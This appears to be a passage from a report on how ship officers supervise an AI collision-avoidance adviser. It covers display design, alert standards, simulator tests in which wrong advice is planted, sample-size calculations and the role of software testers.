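With the advisory system, the officer checks the recommendation before accepting it. The cargo ship's bearing is steady, own ship must give way, and starboard is the correct side. Every check supports the turn because the system is right about the cargo ship. The officer has had no particular reason to look along 030°, and a preview of the manoeuvre would show the water there as empty. A lookout who reports a small boat off the starboard bow at minute 2 would expose the error while all the safe options remained.

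The supervising officer has more information, but none of it shows the boat. The planned track for the next 18 minutes runs over the boat's position. In the drawings by van de Merwe and colleagues, tables beside the radar picture show the status of the sensors. An officer could read that a camera is faulty without connecting this to the turn. The officer is most likely to catch the error by comparing the vessels outside with the circles on the screen and noticing a boat that has no circle. But reading the display takes time, and the ship turns at minute 3 unless the officer stops it.

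The officer on call arrives thinking about the cargo ship, because the alarm was about it. The officer needs three minutes to reach the bridge and understand the traffic, and will spend most of that time on the cargo ship. Own ship would turn a minute later than under the other arrangements and pass about 230 metres from the boat, probably through its nets. The company could require the officer to scan the horizon before reading the screen, but no lookout would have been watching before the officer arrived.

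When the officer judges first, the danger is that a matching recommendation may make the officer more confident while adding little evidence that the water is clear. The officer planned the turn from the same radar and AIS picture that the system used. The system can ask what lies along 030° even if it has detected nothing there. This is a better question than what would happen if the cargo ship slowed down, which would direct the officer's attention to the wrong vessel.

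Someone looking along the new course would find the boat under any of these arrangements. An officer who has to plan the turn probably has the strongest reason to look, and an officer called to an empty bridge has the least time to do so. But a good lookout could matter more than the choice of arrangement.

### When advice appears, and how much of it

In this encounter, the system can delay its advice. With the twelve-minute limit suggested earlier, even an officer who entered no plan would see the advice at minute 5, when a 30° turn would still clear the cargo ship by 1.1 miles.

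Several options are more useful than one when the system has missed something. An officer who spots the boat at minute 2 and has only the 30° turn on the screen must work out another manoeuvre alone. If the screen also lists the 60° turn and the reduction in speed, the officer can choose between them at once. Two or three options are probably enough, because every extra one takes time to read. The screen should also show the assumptions behind each option, such as how quickly the ship loses speed.

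Before accepting a turn, the officer should confirm by eye and on the unprocessed radar picture that the new course is clear. Officers would soon tick a box out of habit. A spoken report from the lookout is harder to give without looking, and if it takes ten seconds, the ship moves only about 80 metres. The officer should not have to confirm facts the system can check, such as the ship's speed. Respondents in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* already worried that an assistant would add distraction and more alarms to the bridge.

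### Showing what the system cannot detect

The blurred camera leaves a gap in the system's view, which the display should mark on the chart. Shading the sector off the starboard bow would show the officer that the recommended turn leads into it. The planned track could also change from a solid to a broken line beyond the system's estimated detection range for a small wooden boat. Here, only the first mile of a 4.5-mile track would be solid. Much more of it would be solid with clean lenses and a calm sea.

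The display should give most prominence to gaps that affect the present course or a recommended one. If it marked every small uncertainty, most of it would be shaded, and officers would learn to ignore it.

When there is no alert, the display should never imply that the water is safe. A green light or the words "all clear" would mean only that the system had found nothing, which was also true three minutes before it turned towards the boat. A neutral message such as "no targets detected, starboard camera degraded" gives the officer a reason to look. When the system loses a sensor altogether, it should remove or mark any advice that depended on that sensor, because officers can easily trust old advice on a screen that looks normal.

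### Rejecting advice and changing limits

The officer should be able to reject a recommendation with one press, without opening a menu or typing a reason. That press should also cancel any turn the system is about to make, but leave the alert about the cargo ship in place, with the minutes to collision still counting down. An officer who rejects the turn at minute 3 and then holds course will avoid the boat but hit the cargo ship at minute 17.

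If recommendations are easy to reject, officers may dismiss good advice without reading it. The system can log each rejection, and the master can discuss unusual patterns after the watch. Asking for a reason during the encounter would penalise the officer for disagreeing when disagreement is most useful.

The master should approve the limits that trigger alerts, because a limit left over from an earlier part of the voyage can make the whole arrangement fail. If somebody set the TCPA limit to six minutes for harbour and forgot to reset it, the first alert about the cargo ship would come at minute 11, with the ships only 2.1 miles apart.

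The officer of the watch may still need to reduce the number of alerts in a busy strait. One solution is to let the officer tighten the alert limits at any time, but relax them only within a range the master has set and for a fixed period, after which they return to the approved values. The display should show any relaxed limit for as long as it applies, and the relieving officer should read the limits aloud at the change of watch. Neither the shore office nor the manufacturer should be able to change the limits during a voyage without the master knowing.

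### What the standards require

SOLAS regulation V/15 sets seven aims for bridge design, equipment and procedures, several of which apply directly to the encounter. The bridge should help the crew fully appraise the situation, give them clear and continuous access to essential information, and show the operational status of automated functions. It should also avoid unnecessary work and distractions, help prevent human error, and detect errors in time for the crew to act. A display that left the camera fault in a distant table would serve these aims poorly.

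However, the regulation governs decisions made in applying six other SOLAS regulations, on matters such as required equipment, the view from the bridge, autopilots and charts. An AI adviser is not required equipment, so V/15 applies to it most clearly when it affects something those regulations cover, for example by sharing the screen of a required radar or steering through the autopilot. Regulation V/18 adds that before approving equipment with new features, a government must ensure that those features support functions at least as effective as those SOLAS requires. This gives regulators a reason to ask how an adviser affects the lookout, but no method for measuring the effect.

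IMO's *Guidelines on Ergonomic Criteria for Bridge Equipment and Layout* (2000) support V/15 by giving designers more practical guidance. IACS (2022) applies the regulation together with those guidelines and international technical standards. An owner can use them to decide where to put the adviser's screen so that the officer can read it without turning away from the window for long.

Bridge alert management is the common system for ranking and presenting alerts from different equipment. IMO set out its requirements in *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010). Apart from emergencies, alerts are classed as alarms, which need immediate attention and action; warnings, which report conditions that may become dangerous; or cautions. The officer should acknowledge a collision alarm at a screen that shows the traffic, because a line of text isn't enough to judge the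 danger.

*Bridge alert management*, a British document on approval tests, includes a check that if an officer silences an alert remotely but doesn't acknowledge it, the sound starts again after 30 seconds. In that time own ship covers about 230 metres. This prevents an officer from silencing an alert once and forgetting it, but officers can still acknowledge an alarm without finding out what caused it, as the ECDIS study found. *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2022), a guideline from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), explains that the alert management standard takes precedence when other alert requirements conflict with it. A maker who gives an adviser its own scheme of colours and sounds therefore works against the purpose of a common system.

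Two further IMO standards deal with displays. Resolution MSC.191(79) covers how equipment presents navigational information, including symbols and the marking of doubtful data. Resolution MSC.252(83) covers integrated navigation systems, which combine several instruments and tasks. Together they should ensure that an officer new to the ship recognises the cargo ship's symbol and can tell when a sensor has failed.

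These standards cover information and alerts well but give little guidance on recommendations. They define a priority for a collision alarm but not for a recommendation such as "turn to 030°". They also do not specify whether the officer should see the evidence before the recommendation, how many alternatives to show, what should happen after the officer rejects the advice, or how often officers may accept wrong advice in a test. Alert management also cannot help with the fishing boat until a sensor detects it.

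A system could therefore meet every display and alert standard while leading officers towards the boat. Standards could first add simple requirements, such as marking gaps in detection along a recommended course and keeping the danger visible after an officer rejects the advice. There is not yet enough evidence from licensed officers to set a standard for the number of options or the exact timing of advice.

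### Planting the error in a simulator

A company can find out whether its officers have effective control by giving them wrong advice in a simulator. Marine Technology Magazine (2026) notes that the industry has no common benchmark for autonomous navigation and pays too little attention to how people supervise it and intervene. For now, each owner has to design its own test.

The fishing-boat encounter needs two versions that look identical on the adviser's display. The recommended turn is unsafe in one because the boat is there, and good in the other because the water is clear. As in the experiment proposed earlier, the error should come without warning, after a run of correct advice. To give the officers a fair chance of noticing the error, the simulator must show the boat through the window and on the unprocessed radar picture. Still images would not be enough. The Antwerp researchers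 suggest short videos or online demonstrations for future surveys because their own images may have been too unrealistic.

The 70 traffic situations by van de Merwe and colleagues are a useful model for building more encounters. In half of them, obstacles ruled out some of own ship's manoeuvres. In one crossing, for example, a buoy restricted the ship that had to give way. Twelve situations contained no collision, which matters because officers who expect trouble every time don't behave as they would at sea. An owner could also have independent navigators review its encounters, as those researchers did, to confirm that the planted advice is wrong, and drop any encounter on which the navigators disagree.

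Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Some of the encounters should therefore begin just after a change of watch.

Software can also search for errors that a particular product makes. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) simulates own ship and two others. Own ship's collision-avoidance system deals with threats in order of priority and cannot consider them all at once. The method varies the other ships' tracks to find combinations in which own ship hits at least one of them. The researchers chose a simplified system with a known weakness, so the study does not show how often commercial products fail this way. But encounters found by such a search would make better tests than invented ones, because officers would face mistakes their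 own system could make.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to record it in the fishing-boat encounter |
| --- | --- |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Share of officers who turn to 030° when the boat is there |
| Acceptance of right advice | Share who turn to 030° when the water is clear |
| Time to detection | Time from minute 2, when the boat becomes visible, until the officer first mentions it or acts on it |
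| Passing distance | Smallest distance from either vessel after whatever the officer does |

The analysis should keep the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice separate. Suppose officers with an old display accept 85% of right advice and 68% of wrong advice, while those with a new display accept 57% and 40%. Both rates have fallen by 28 percentage points, so the new display has made officers more suspicious but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

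Average detection times can also mislead, because an officer who never notices the boat has no detection time. Leaving such officers out would make detection with a poor display seem faster than it was, so the report should state how many never noticed the boat. Measuring passing distance helps identify officers who reject the bad turn but choose something equally dangerous, such as holding course towards the cargo ship.

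One group should do the encounters without the adviser. Otherwise the company could learn that a new display is better than the old one, but not whether either is better than having officers make their own plans using radar and what they see through the window.

### How many officers?

In the collision game described earlier, students followed 68% of wrong recommendations. Suppose a company hopes a new display will reduce this to 40% among its officers. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large (the test's power), and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The usual approximation for the number of trials in each group is

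n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. With 0.68 and 0.40, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.2176 + 0.24) / 0.0784 ≈ 46.

A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 49 trials per group. Either way, the company needs nearly a hundred officers for the two groups if each officer meets the error once. Smaller improvements take far more trials to detect, with about 360 per group needed to tell 68% from 58%.

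The test can use fewer officers if each one faces several errors. However, an officer who misses one error is more likely to miss the next, so the trials are not independent. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per officer and ρ measures how alike one officer's decisions are. With four errors each and a ρ of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 88 trials, or 22 officers. This halves the number of officers, but by the fourth error they may well be expecting another.

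A small company cannot run such a test alone, but it could join others that use the same product or ask the maker to pay for a larger trial. A test with ten officers can still reveal a confusing label or a reject button that is hard to find, but it is too small to establish an acceptance rate.

### Testing again after months of use

Officers who have just completed a course on the adviser will probably check it carefully. The company also needs to know how they use it after six months of good advice. *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2021) studied this kind of adaptation in car drivers. The company could repeat the test at that point with the same officers and a new encounter of similar difficulty. The wrong advice should have a different cause, since anyone who remembers the fishing boat will look for another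 one.

If officers accepted wrong advice more often over time, that would suggest complacency, especially if they also took longer to notice the evidence against it. If officers without the adviser also got slower over the same months, the cause might instead be fatigue or a change in the crew's routine. Logs from real voyages can supplement the test by showing how quickly officers accept advice, but they seldom show whether an officer looked out of the window first.

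The company should use the results to change the display or the procedures, not just to remind officers to be careful. If many officers fail to notice the boat because they are reading the screen, the company can shorten the text or assign a lookout. It can use the discrepancy drills described earlier for practice, but should keep the test encounters secret.

### The people who test the system

Before any officer uses a collision-avoidance system, testers have to judge whether the software is good enough. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) examines this judgement. The researchers work at DNV, which approves such systems. Their paper is a review and an argument, and it includes no experiment on testers.

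The number of possible encounters is far too large for people to examine by hand. Some failures would turn up within months of operation, while others might occur once in a hundred years. In DNV's prototype, software generates encounters, runs them in a simulator and scores the results against rules such as the COLREGs. It then uses the scores to generate new encounters in areas where the system being tested performed badly.

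Terms such as "ample time" and "good seamanship" are hard to score automatically because the rules' drafters deliberately left them flexible. Researchers have tried to turn the rules into formal logic or numerical penalties, but someone still has to decide whether a manoeuvre with a good score makes sense. Vasanthan and colleagues therefore want people with navigational expertise to review the overall results, spot-check individual runs and add encounters drawn from accidents and known weaknesses. Testers also learn from this work what the system can and cannot do.

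Their main conclusion is that as software takes over tasks from navigators, testers "inherit" some of the responsibilities that went with those tasks. On a traditional bridge, a tester approves a radar and the officer decides how to use it. If the software chooses the manoeuvre, the tester has in effect judged many of those choices in advance, and needs the tools, knowledge and support to do so. "Inherit" describes the testers' work well but would be misleading as a legal description, because the officer of the watch has not lost any duties.

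Testers may also become complacent, because reading through thousands of encounters marked as passed is much like being an officer watching a reliable system. Vasanthan and colleagues rely on spot checks but do not measure how many faults these catch. A classification society could measure this by planting known failures among the automatic passes, just as an owner plants wrong advice on a simulated watch.

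Approval can also go out of date, because developers update the software throughout its life and some systems may continue to learn after installation. Vasanthan and colleagues point out that existing rules require makers to consider design changes but do not explicitly require new software tests. An update that helps the system detect small boats earlier could also change which turn it recommends or when the recommendation appears, so officers who had learned how the old version behaved would need testing again too.
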